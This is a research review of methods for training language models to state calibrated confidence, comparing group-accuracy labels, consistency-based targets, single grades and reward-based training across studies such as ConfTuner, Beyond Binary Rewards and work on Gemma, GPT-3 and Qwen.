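*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* labels every question with the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, including questions the model always gets wrong. The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and compared them with the answer key. After training, the ECE of a small Llama model on new GSM8K questions fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. Its Brier score was 0.145, better than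 the 0.204 it would get by stating its overall accuracy every time. A smaller Qwen model improved less. Its ECE also fell to 0.06, but its Brier score of 0.229 was worse than the 0.211 it would get from a constant figure.

Training the Llama model on random labels gave an ECE only 0.05 higher than training it on the real labels. Roughly two thirds of the improvement in ECE therefore didn't depend on matching labels to questions. A lower ECE after training is weak evidence that a model has learned which of its answers to doubt.

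Labels from ten answers are also noisy. If the model's true accuracy on a question is *p*, the label has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10), which is about 16 percentage points when *p* is 50% and 9 when it is 90%. If the model gets a question right half the time, the label has a one in nine chance of falling below 30% or above 70%. A model with a true accuracy of 74% on a question would get all ten answers right 5% of the time, so a label of 100% doesn't show that the model is always right.

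### A preregistered failure on Gemma

In April 2026, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reported an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on labels of this kind. The researcher, Jon-Paul Cacioli, registered the method and the criteria for success before collecting any evaluation data. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The model got all ten right on 963 questions and none right on 729, leaving only 308 with a mix of right and wrong answers.

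To avoid training the model on wrong answers, the project kept only questions where the most common answer was right. This left 1,107 questions, and 87% of them had the highest confidence label, which was 95%. The model already stated very high confidence on nearly every question, and it learned to keep doing so. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The project had to stop under its registered criteria.

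Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. This fix was exploratory and was tested on only one model with one random seed.

The repaired model almost always stated one of two confidence levels. It stated 95% on 498 of the 1,000 test questions and got 77.1% of them right. It stated 5% on another 494 and got 22.3% right. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18 and a Brier score of 0.21, although the paper reports neither. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would lower the Brier score to about 0.175 without more training.

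Cacioli attributes the two-number output to the labels, since 85% of them were at one extreme or the other. Writing only the most likely label probably contributed too. A model that gives "95%" a 70% chance and "5%" a 30% chance would write "95%", although the average is 68%. The experiment didn't test whether this contributed.

The paper also reports that fine-tuning preserved about 77.5% of the signal in the ten-sample labels, which had an AUROC of 0.999. That score is unsurprising, because the labels count correct answers and so already use the answer key. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the trained model kept only about 55% of the labels' discrimination. Accuracy on MMLU reportedly rose from 54% to 77%. A gain that large from confidence labels on trivia is hard to believe, and the answer format changed as well. Only 66 of the control model's 498 answers were readable, so the control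 doesn't establish whether the labels caused the gain.

Gemma's results also suggest that repeated sampling can be a poor use of a limited budget. Suppose a network can't tell some group of questions apart, so it has to learn their average accuracy. With *τ*² and *σ*² defined as for partial pooling, but with each question as its own cell, *B* answers in total and *k* per question give an estimated average with a variance of

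(*kτ*² + *σ*²)/*B*.

This variance is smallest when *k* is 1. For questions that vary as much as Gemma's, ten answers to each of 200 questions give about nine times the variance of one answer to each of 2,000. Repeated answers make more sense when questions with known answers are scarce, or when the training method needs written labels between 0% and 100%.

### Agreement without an answer key

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers to each question and, instead of grading them, use another language model to check which ones contradict each other. An answer's confidence is the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. They turn this share into a phrase, such as "likely" for shares above 55% and up to 70%, and train the model to include the phrase in its answer.

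In the multiplication example, five of the other nine answers agree with the wrong answer, 3,891, so its confidence is 56%. Three of the other nine agree with the right answer, 3,901, so its confidence is 33%. The training examples would pair 3,891 with "likely" and 3,901 with "somewhat doubtful".

Eikema and colleagues accept this. They want the model to report how much its own answers vary, and they leave correctness to the rest of its training. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation, OLMo 2 13B improved from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, and a version that predicted a number reached 0.81. They acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong.

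Consistency is therefore a confidence target in this report's sense only if it happens to match accuracy, which depends on the model and the questions. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, by Mark Steyvers, Catarina Belem and Padhraic Smyth, measures the difference. Taking the share of ten answers that match the commonest one as the model's confidence gives these calibration errors:

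| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| GSM8K | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 0.08 | 0.04 |

On trivia, raw consistency was already fairly well calibrated. On the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1-mini often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

### Accuracy at each level of consistency

Steyvers and colleagues fix this by measuring how often consistent answers are right:

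1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. Find the commonest answer and count how often it appears.
3. Put questions with the same count in one group.
4. Use the share of commonest answers in that group that are right as the target for all its questions.

This is group labelling, with questions grouped by how consistently the model answers them. There are at most ten groups, because the most common answer can appear only one to ten times. The label for a group of 500 questions has a standard error of at most about 2 points, compared with up to 16 points for a label based on ten answers to one question. But a question the model always gets right receives the same label as one where it always repeats the same mistake.

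Making the labels requires only the total number of correct answers in each group, although the study had individual grades. A developer could group a hospital's questions by how consistently the model answers them, then ask the hospital for how many questions in each group the model's most common answer was right. The hospital wouldn't have to reveal the grade for any individual answer.

To test replacing raw consistency with measured accuracy, the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on each kind of label and left the other steps unchanged.

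| Test questions | AUROC, raw | AUROC, measured | ECE, raw | ECE, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Training on measured accuracy instead of raw consistency greatly improved calibration but barely changed discrimination. That makes sense if accuracy rises with consistency, because both sets of labels then rank the questions almost identically. A developer might get a similar result by training on raw consistency and then correcting the model's stated confidence with a single curve, though the study didn't test this.

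The researchers removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed from these test sets, so that other levels of agreement would be better represented. This lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 54% to 31% on MMLU-Pro and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA. It also doubled the calibration error of raw consistency on TriviaQA, from 0.08 to 0.16. The benefit of measured accuracy is therefore probably smaller on ordinary trivia questions than in the table.

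After training, the model stated its confidence in a single response, and this confidence separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well as consistency across ten samples did. On the same kind of test questions, consistency had an AUROC of 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA.

With so few possible labels, the model might learn to repeat the same few numbers, so the researchers added random noise of up to 5 points in either direction to each target. On TriviaQA, the model trained with noise used 81 distinct confidence values, compared with 12 for the model trained without it. The extra values made the confidence look more precise but didn't make it more informative. Across the three test sets, the AUROC was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without, and the ECE was 0.04 with noise and 0.05 without. A user shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 83% on one answer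 and 80% on another.

The study defines the target as the accuracy of all questions with the same consistency "in the dataset" and shows a separate curve for each dataset, so the reference class seems to be a level of consistency within one dataset. The study also includes a model trained on all three datasets together, but doesn't specify whether each dataset kept its own mapping from consistency to accuracy. Pooling them into one mapping would matter because eight matching answers out of ten may mean 35% accuracy on a hard exam and much higher accuracy on trivia. With separate mappings, the model has to recognize what kind of question it faces, and it has no mapping to follow for a new kind.

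The researchers took the model trained on all three datasets and tested it on new kinds of questions. The last two columns show results for a model that they also trained to say which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

| New questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE, both tasks | AUROC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
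| MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Discrimination improved on all three, and so did calibration on the medical and legal questions. But calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. It also got worse there for Llama-3.1-70B, whose ECE on TruthfulQA rose from 0.08 to 0.18. The models may have learned to state numbers that are too low for TruthfulQA, where they are right on about 80% of questions, because they were much less accurate on the training sets. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

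Training on comparisons alone didn't improve the numerical confidence, and training on numbers alone didn't reliably improve the comparisons. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both gave better numbers on new subjects than training on numbers alone. The comparison labels don't need an answer key, because the question with the higher consistency is counted as the correct choice.

*Uncertainty Distillation* also relates consistency to accuracy, but uses 100 samples per question and isotonic regression instead of separate groups. It labels each answer by its own frequency, so the answers 3,891 and 3,901 could get different targets. The model learns five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". On MMLU, a small Llama model trained this way had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when simply asked for its confidence. But its accuracy was 53%, compared with 61% with simple prompting.

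The developer can also choose how many wrong answers to include in the training examples. Leaving them out may protect accuracy, but it also removes many of the low-confidence labels, as the filter did in the Gemma experiment.

### Training on single grades

ConfTuner, by Li and colleagues, needs only one graded answer per question. If the answer has probability *η* of being right and the model gives probability *qᵢ* to the confidence number *i*, the expected loss is

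Σ *qᵢ*(*η* − *i*/100)² + *η*(1 − *η*).

The sum is a weighted average of squared errors, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the number closest to *η*. If an answer has a two-thirds chance of being right, the model does best by always writing "67". Its most likely number is then also the right confidence, which avoids the problem of a model that writes only 5% or 95%.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. A Llama model's expected calibration error (ECE) on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.48 to 0.04, and its average over five datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11. On HotpotQA, Ministral's ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.10, but Qwen's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, and Qwen's training evidently didn't get close to it. They note that calibration in practice also depends on the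 data, the model's architecture and the training process.

Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the model 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected reward is

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

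The model does best by stating *q* = *p* and choosing the answer with the highest *p*. It can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, because that scores 0, while an honest 50% guess scores 0.25.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic penalty, the honest 50% guess would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, lower than the deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded rule.

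They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
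| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The model in the second row seems to state nearly 100% every time, since it is wrong on 37% of questions and its ECE is also 0.37. The confidence reward fixed this with little loss of accuracy. Stating 62% on every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.235, so most of the improvement came from correcting the average confidence. On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.21 with the confidence reward, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 with the reward for correctness only.

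Reinforcement learning also keeps the grades up to date. A written target describes the model before training and can become wrong if training changes the answers, as happened when Gemma's accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Damani and colleagues grade new answers throughout training, so the model's confidence has to follow its changing accuracy. They suggest this is one reason their method generalizes better. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

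### Which targets have researchers compared directly?

Steyvers and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of targets because they tested raw consistency against measured accuracy with the same model, questions and training procedure. The experiments with random and shuffled labels are also informative, but they compare a useful target with a useless one.

Li and colleagues compare ConfTuner with SaySelf, a method whose targets come from consistency across many responses. On HotpotQA with the Llama model, ConfTuner's ECE was 0.04 and SaySelf's was 0.34. ConfTuner also needed only 2,000 sampled answers, compared with 9 million for SaySelf. But the methods differ in their losses and training sets as well as their targets, so we can't tell which difference explains the gap in ECE.

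Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, come closer to comparing single grades with a target based on consistency. They sample several answers to a question and measure how much the meanings vary. They then use Platt scaling, fitted on a separate set of graded answers, to convert that variation into a probability of error. They train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on either this target or single grades.

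| Training | ECE, trivia and search questions | AUROC | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Single grades, Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated variation | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The target based on variation gave much better calibration, while single grades gave slightly better discrimination. However, the two targets were also trained with different penalties. Single grades used the squared error, and the target based on variation used the absolute error, with no penalty for errors below 5 points. An absolute penalty wouldn't work with single grades, because a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%. Using a squared penalty for both targets could have separated the effect of the target from the effect of the penalty.

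The difference on GSM8K is also hard to interpret. Both models ranked those answers equally well, so they differ in their level of confidence. A level learned from trivia can suit mathematics problems partly by luck, and the study tested only one model and one new dataset.

Training details can matter as much as the target. Damani and colleagues' Brier reward gave an ECE of 0.03 on the questions it was trained for, while Jenane and colleagues' version gave 0.16 with a model of the same size. Damani and colleagues trained all the model's weights on answers and confidence together, whereas Jenane and colleagues kept the answers fixed and trained a small set of added weights. The two studies also used different questions.

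None of these studies also trained its model on the accuracy of a topic or question type, as Lin and colleagues did with arithmetic. Li and colleagues criticize such labels but don't include them among their baselines. A direct test would train the same model separately on topic accuracies, accuracies at each consistency level, and single grades, with the same questions, number of graded answers and squared penalty each time.

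## What does each kind of target teach a model about its own competence?

Group labels reward a model only for recognizing the group. In theory, a model that fits them closely will be more confident on easy groups than on hard ones, but its confidence won't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a group.

We can see this by splitting up the Brier score. Take a group with accuracy *t*, and let *f* be the stated confidence and *y* the grade for each answer. Then

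average of (*f* − *y*)² = average of (*f* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*) − 2 × covariance of *f* and *y*.

The covariance is positive when correct answers in the group tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones. Group labels train only the first term on the right-hand side. That term is smallest when every answer gets the confidence *t*, which makes the covariance zero. Single grades train the whole expression, so they also reward a higher covariance, as long as the network has information that distinguishes the answers.

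The labels don't control how the model identifies a group, though. Suppose a model has an internal sign of difficulty, such as spreading its probability over many answers. This sign is stronger on average in hard groups, so a partly trained model might use it as a proxy for the group. Its confidence would then vary within groups, perhaps usefully, until further training on the labels removed the variation.

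### Group labels and single grades on GPT-3

Lin and colleagues tried both kinds of label with GPT-3 in 2022. They generated questions for 21 arithmetic tasks and divided the tasks into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format. The main training set had about 10,000 questions, 100 from each sub-task, mostly addition and subtraction. Each question's label was GPT-3's accuracy on its sub-task, despite the problem with 10 × 10.

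For comparison, they trained GPT-3 to label each answer to the same questions "True" or "False", and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. They tested both versions on new kinds of questions. The "Multiply-divide" questions were somewhat harder for GPT-3 than the training set. The "Multi-answer" questions, such as naming any prime number below 208, had several right answers and were much easier. The table shows Brier scores.

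| Source of confidence | Training label | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | Group accuracy | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Written word, five levels | Group accuracy | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Probability of "True" | Single grades | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of the answer itself | None | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Simple difficulty cues | Group accuracy | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Embedding of question and answer | Single grades | 0.312 | 0.140 |
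| Training-set accuracy, for every answer | | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| Test-set accuracy, for every answer | | 0.244 | 0.146 |

(The last row isn't in the paper. The constant's score and calibration error imply that GPT-3 got about 58% of Multi-answer and 18% of Multiply-divide right, and the row follows from those accuracies.)

With written numbers, group labels did much better than single grades on Multi-answer and worse on Multiply-divide. Neither result tells us much about discrimination, because the average level of confidence had such a large effect. On Multi-answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 38 points for single grades and 16 points for group labels. Gaps of that size add at least 0.147 and 0.027 to the Brier score. Subtracting them leaves at most about 0.19 in both cases, so the level of confidence could explain the entire difference. The same calculation on Multiply-divide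 leaves at most 0.12 for group labels and 0.11 for single grades. (These figures are approximate because the gaps come from binned data.)

The output format also differed, as one version wrote its confidence as a number and the other's was the probability of a single token. Format matters, because switching from numbers to words worsened the score on Multi-answer by 0.07 and improved it on Multiply-divide by 0.028, although both versions' labels were based on the same group accuracies. Always writing the most likely number mattered less. When Lin and colleagues instead averaged the model's five most likely numbers, its scores improved by only 0.005 on each test.

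The two versions also stopped training at different points. Lin and colleagues stopped the group-label version after about 2,700 examples, when its squared error against the individual grades in the training set was no longer falling. They had no such signal for the version trained on single grades, which they think probably overfitted. The group-label version therefore had extra protection against overfitting, but a developer with only group totals couldn't have used it because it required the individual grades.

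The reason they needed to stop early supports the theory. Beyond that point, the model fitted its labels better and better, while its error against individual grades stayed level or rose. If the first term in the formula above falls and the total doesn't, the covariance within groups must have shrunk. Lin and colleagues explain this with a sub-task of two questions, of which GPT-3 gets one right. A model that states 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one has no error against the grades, but training on the labels pulls both numbers to 50%. (The training loss was on tokens, not squared distances, so the formula applies only loosely.)

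Lin and colleagues also tried training on Multiply-divide. Group labels and single grades then scored nearly the same on addition and subtraction, at 0.170 and 0.173 (lower is better). Group labels did better on Multi-answer, at 0.363 against 0.439 for single grades, but both were far worse than the 0.244 for always stating the test set's accuracy.

### Did GPT-3 learn more than simple cues?

A model might give accurate confidence estimates on arithmetic just by learning that large numbers are hard. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same group labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear classifier on embeddings of each question and answer to predict whether the answer was right.

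For this comparison, the paper lists scores of 0.290 and 0.127 for the fine-tuned model, instead of the 0.220 and 0.155 in its main results. An appendix shows that 0.290 and 0.127 are the scores of the version that used words. The choice of version affects the conclusion, because the version with words barely beats the simple cues on Multi-answer, while the version with numbers loses to the embeddings on Multiply-divide. Both versions beat the cues on both tests, though, so the cues can't explain everything GPT-3 learned.

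The embeddings did fairly well on Multiply-divide, which suggests that GPT-3 already had information about difficulty before fine-tuning. Putting 50 labeled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning gave nearly the same calibration. Fifty examples are too few to cover all the sub-tasks, so the model was probably using features it already had. Results were very slightly better when the five confidence levels had made-up names like "john" and "sam" instead of "lowest" and "highest".

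None of this shows whether GPT-3's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones within a sub-task. Lin and colleagues report scores for whole test sets, and a model can score well by recognizing which kinds of questions are hard.

### Ten models trained on their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) gave each question its own target and examined what the models learned. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option directly. The target was the probability the model gave the right option, which is the accuracy it would have if sampled endlessly on that question.

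The model had to predict this accuracy before answering. The prediction came from a probe, a weighted sum of the network's final activations, which was trained together with a small set of added weights. Models were tested on whole topics left out of their training data. For example, medical models were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease after training on 18 other medical categories.

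The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on these held-out topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of this increase could come from measuring confidence with a probe after training instead of using the models' written numbers. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, so 0.73 doesn't show that the models were calibrated.

The researchers then compared confidence with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the option probabilities are. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

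Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on the medical test questions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was overconfident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. On four-option arithmetic questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

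Arithmetic was an exception because its test questions resembled the training questions, not because of the subject itself. The held-out questions were easy multiplications, and the training set included easy additions and harder multiplications. When models trained on arithmetic answered academic or medical questions, their confidence tracked consistency, and the same happened when models trained on those subjects answered arithmetic questions. Across individual questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the distance from the training data grew, with a correlation of 0.49.

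The order of learning fits this pattern. On the academic and medical questions, the models first learned to track consistency. Later they learned their accuracy on the individual training questions, but this didn't carry over to the held-out topics.

Consistency is easy to calculate from a network's output, so the probe might just have been reading that output. To check, Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network and retrained everything. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on held-out topics fell to 0.55. Confidence still tracked consistency on academic and medical questions, but its especially close match to accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

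### Knowing oneself from inside and from outside

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency *first-person* metacognition, since the model uses a property of its own internal state. They compare tracking accuracy to *third-person* knowledge, since the model has learned from examples how well it does on certain topics, as an outside observer could. Tracking consistency works on any question but misses confident mistakes. Tracking accuracy can catch those mistakes, though only on familiar topics.

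Training with squared error would produce the same result on unfamiliar topics if the network couldn't tell reliably right answers from reliably wrong ones, because a network can't learn a distinction it has no information about, even from finer targets. The training targets were specific to each question, but on new topics the network's outputs ended up close to Steyvers and colleagues' labels, which depend only on consistency.

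Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its own confident mistakes, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiment supports this for models of the size they tested that recall facts without reasoning. It doesn't cover models that reason first, and Fedorova and colleagues found that written reasoning contained useful signs of error. The models also couldn't answer questions with the added weights, so the researchers trained a separate predictor from each model. A model that uses the same weights to answer and to state its confidence could behave differently.

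The study also has no group-label condition. Training the same ten models on topic averages would show whether models learn only third-person knowledge from group labels, or whether they also pick up consistency because it differs between topics.

### Can a model predict its own mistakes better than another model can?

If a model has inside information about its own correctness, it should predict its own mistakes better than another model trained on the same grades. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in one case. After training on graded answers, Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers by likely correctness better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

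They also tested how much a model can learn from the questions alone. They kept the original grades but replaced all the answers in the training set with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the grade. They compare this to someone who speaks only English but has a record of how often a friend, Alice, makes mistakes in each language, and who can recognize which language Alice is speaking and look up her error rate without understanding what she says. The model trained on replaced answers did surprisingly well but clearly worse than the one trained on the real answers. The original model had therefore learned partly to recognize topics, but it had also learned something about which answers fit which questions.

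A second model that knows the subject better can gain an advantage by checking the answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Generalized Correctness Models* by hiding the answers. The table shows AUROC on about 3,500 MMLU questions, where each model learned to predict its own grades and the other model's.

| Model that predicts | Qwen's grades, question only | Llama's grades, question only | Qwen's grades, with answer | Llama's grades, with answer |
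|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

With the answers visible, Qwen predicted Llama's grades much better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. The gap was smaller when the models saw only the question. Averaged over both targets, the AUROC was 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for prediction of the other model. A difference that small may be chance, and Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across several other models.

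They also trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, including itself. It then predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own answers alone. The other models' answers evidently helped, although the combined training set was also eight times as large.

Similar results could hide some self-knowledge, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A second model that can predict its own errors will therefore usually predict the first model's correctness too. On full test sets, probes using a model's own activations had no reliable advantage in predicting its correctness over probes using another model's activations for the same questions.

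They then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a modest advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The advantage first appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and then grew, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to recall the fact. There was no advantage in mathematics. This is reasonable evidence of some self-knowledge, but the selection exaggerates its practical value. On these questions, any signal about the second model's own success is misleading about the first model's, and a developer can't identify these questions without grading both models' answers.

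Research on whether models can predict their own behavior, rather than their correctness, is just as mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple classifier on the input text's embeddings did as well as the models themselves on the introspection tests the paper examined. But in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a model trained to report on its own actions did so substantially better than outside models trained on the same data. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that models' privileged access to information about themselves is possible for some tasks but not universal or reliable.

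A model can give well-calibrated, useful confidence reports without introspection if it has learned its own record on many kinds of questions. Another model could have learned that same record.

### Is it honest to state a group's accuracy?

Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally and won't misrepresent any of it. Group labels seem to conflict with this. If a network can tell that 10 × 10 is easy, training it to state 30% teaches it to report less than it can tell. Their own results suggest that numbers learned from group labels can leave out useful information available in the model's output probabilities. On Multiply-divide, the probabilities that the untrained GPT-3 gave to its answers had a better Brier score (0.104) than the numbers it wrote after training on group labels (0.155).

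A defender of group labels could reply that 30% is a true statement about two-digit multiplications, and that the model's internal signals may be wrong. The confident mistakes in Yax and colleagues' study support the second point, and so do two other papers. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined cases where a model firmly rejected its own right answer or firmly endorsed its own wrong one. Probes trained to detect correctness often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. They seem to have tracked the model's judgement of its answer more than whether the answer was correct, at least in these deliberately selected cases and in models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B gave the highest confidence score on 80%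 of the puzzles that didn't contain enough information for a definite answer.

An invented example shows when the reply works. A model answers 100 questions of one type. Internally, it is sure of 70 answers and unsure of the other 30. Of the sure answers, 56 are right, and of the unsure ones, 4 are right. A group label would be 60% for every answer, while training on single grades would lead the model to report about 80% when it is sure and 13% when it is unsure. Now suppose users also ask a new type of question, where the model is sure just as often but only 30% of its sure answers are right. Its unsure answers are as accurate as before.

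| Stated confidence | Brier score, original type | Brier score, new type |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0.240 | 0.310 |
| 80% when sure, 13% when unsure | 0.147 | 0.357 |

The group label is safer on the new type, but it loses about twice as much on the original type as it gains on the new one, so it does better overall only if more than two thirds of questions are the new type. It is also badly wrong on the new type, where the model's accuracy is only 25%, and being cautious about internal signals doesn't make an old group's accuracy apply to a new group.

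The other half of the reply, that the group's accuracy is a true statement, holds even if members of the group get different numbers. In the example, 80% and 13% still average 60% over the original questions. When a developer has individual grades, the honesty objection therefore seems mostly right, and it is fair to judge group labels by what they leave out.

A developer who has only totals may have no better number to use. The problem is then mainly the wording. "30% confident" sounds like a judgment of this particular answer, but "I get about 30% of two-digit multiplications right" is accurate and lets the user allow for an unusually easy question. The developer could train the model to use the second wording with the same label.

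### Checking what a model has learned

A developer with a sample of graded answers can test whether a model's confidence carries information beyond group accuracies. The three checks below adapt methods from the studies above. No published study appears to have run all three on models trained with different targets.

**Discrimination within groups.** The AUROC for a whole test set can be high even if the model's confidence depends only on which group a problem is in. On the thousand multiplications, stating 90% for easy problems and 15% for hard ones gives an AUROC of 0.79 overall but only 0.50 within each group. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests a method that estimates confidence from a model's past attempts, both overall and among questions of equal difficulty. It measures a question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it. The method's advantage over the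 model's stated confidence was 0.08 overall and 0.05 among questions of equal difficulty, so differences in difficulty explained only part of it.

**Grades shuffled within groups.** The developer trains a second model after shuffling the grades among the questions in each group. Each group's accuracy stays the same, but the grades no longer depend on the individual question. If the original model does no better than the second on new questions, it has learned only the group accuracies. Shuffling labels across the whole training set, as in the Gemma experiment, is a weaker test because it also removes the differences between groups. Shuffling within groups has no effect on group labels, since all the labels in a group are identical.

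**A predictor that sees only the question.** The developer trains a separate predictor on the same grades, without access to the model's answers or activations. *No Answer Needed* (2025) builds such predictors from text embeddings, with logistic regression or decision trees. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) explains that they are needed because error rates often differ by subject, so a predictor can look self-aware just by recognizing the subject. If the model's confidence is no better than the question-only predictor's, there is no evidence that the model uses anything beyond the question.

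The results together can separate several explanations.

| What the confidence reflects | AUROC within groups | Better than shuffled grades? | Better than question-only predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group accuracy | 0.50 | No | No |
| Finer difficulty visible in the question | Above 0.50 | Yes | No |
| The particular answer or the model's internal state | Above 0.50 | Yes | Yes |

The last row needs careful interpretation because a weak question-only predictor is easy to beat. A model that sees its answer before stating its confidence may also beat the predictor by checking that answer, as Qwen did with Llama's answers. To test for self-knowledge, the developer would need to give another capable model the same questions and answers and train it on the same grades.

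These checks don't need a huge sample. With 600 graded answers split into ten equal groups, and half the answers in each group correct, the average within-group AUROC has a standard error of about 0.024 when its true value is 0.50. A developer who trained on published totals could therefore detect a within-group AUROC of about 0.57 by grading a few hundred answers, even if that sample was too small to measure each group's accuracy well.
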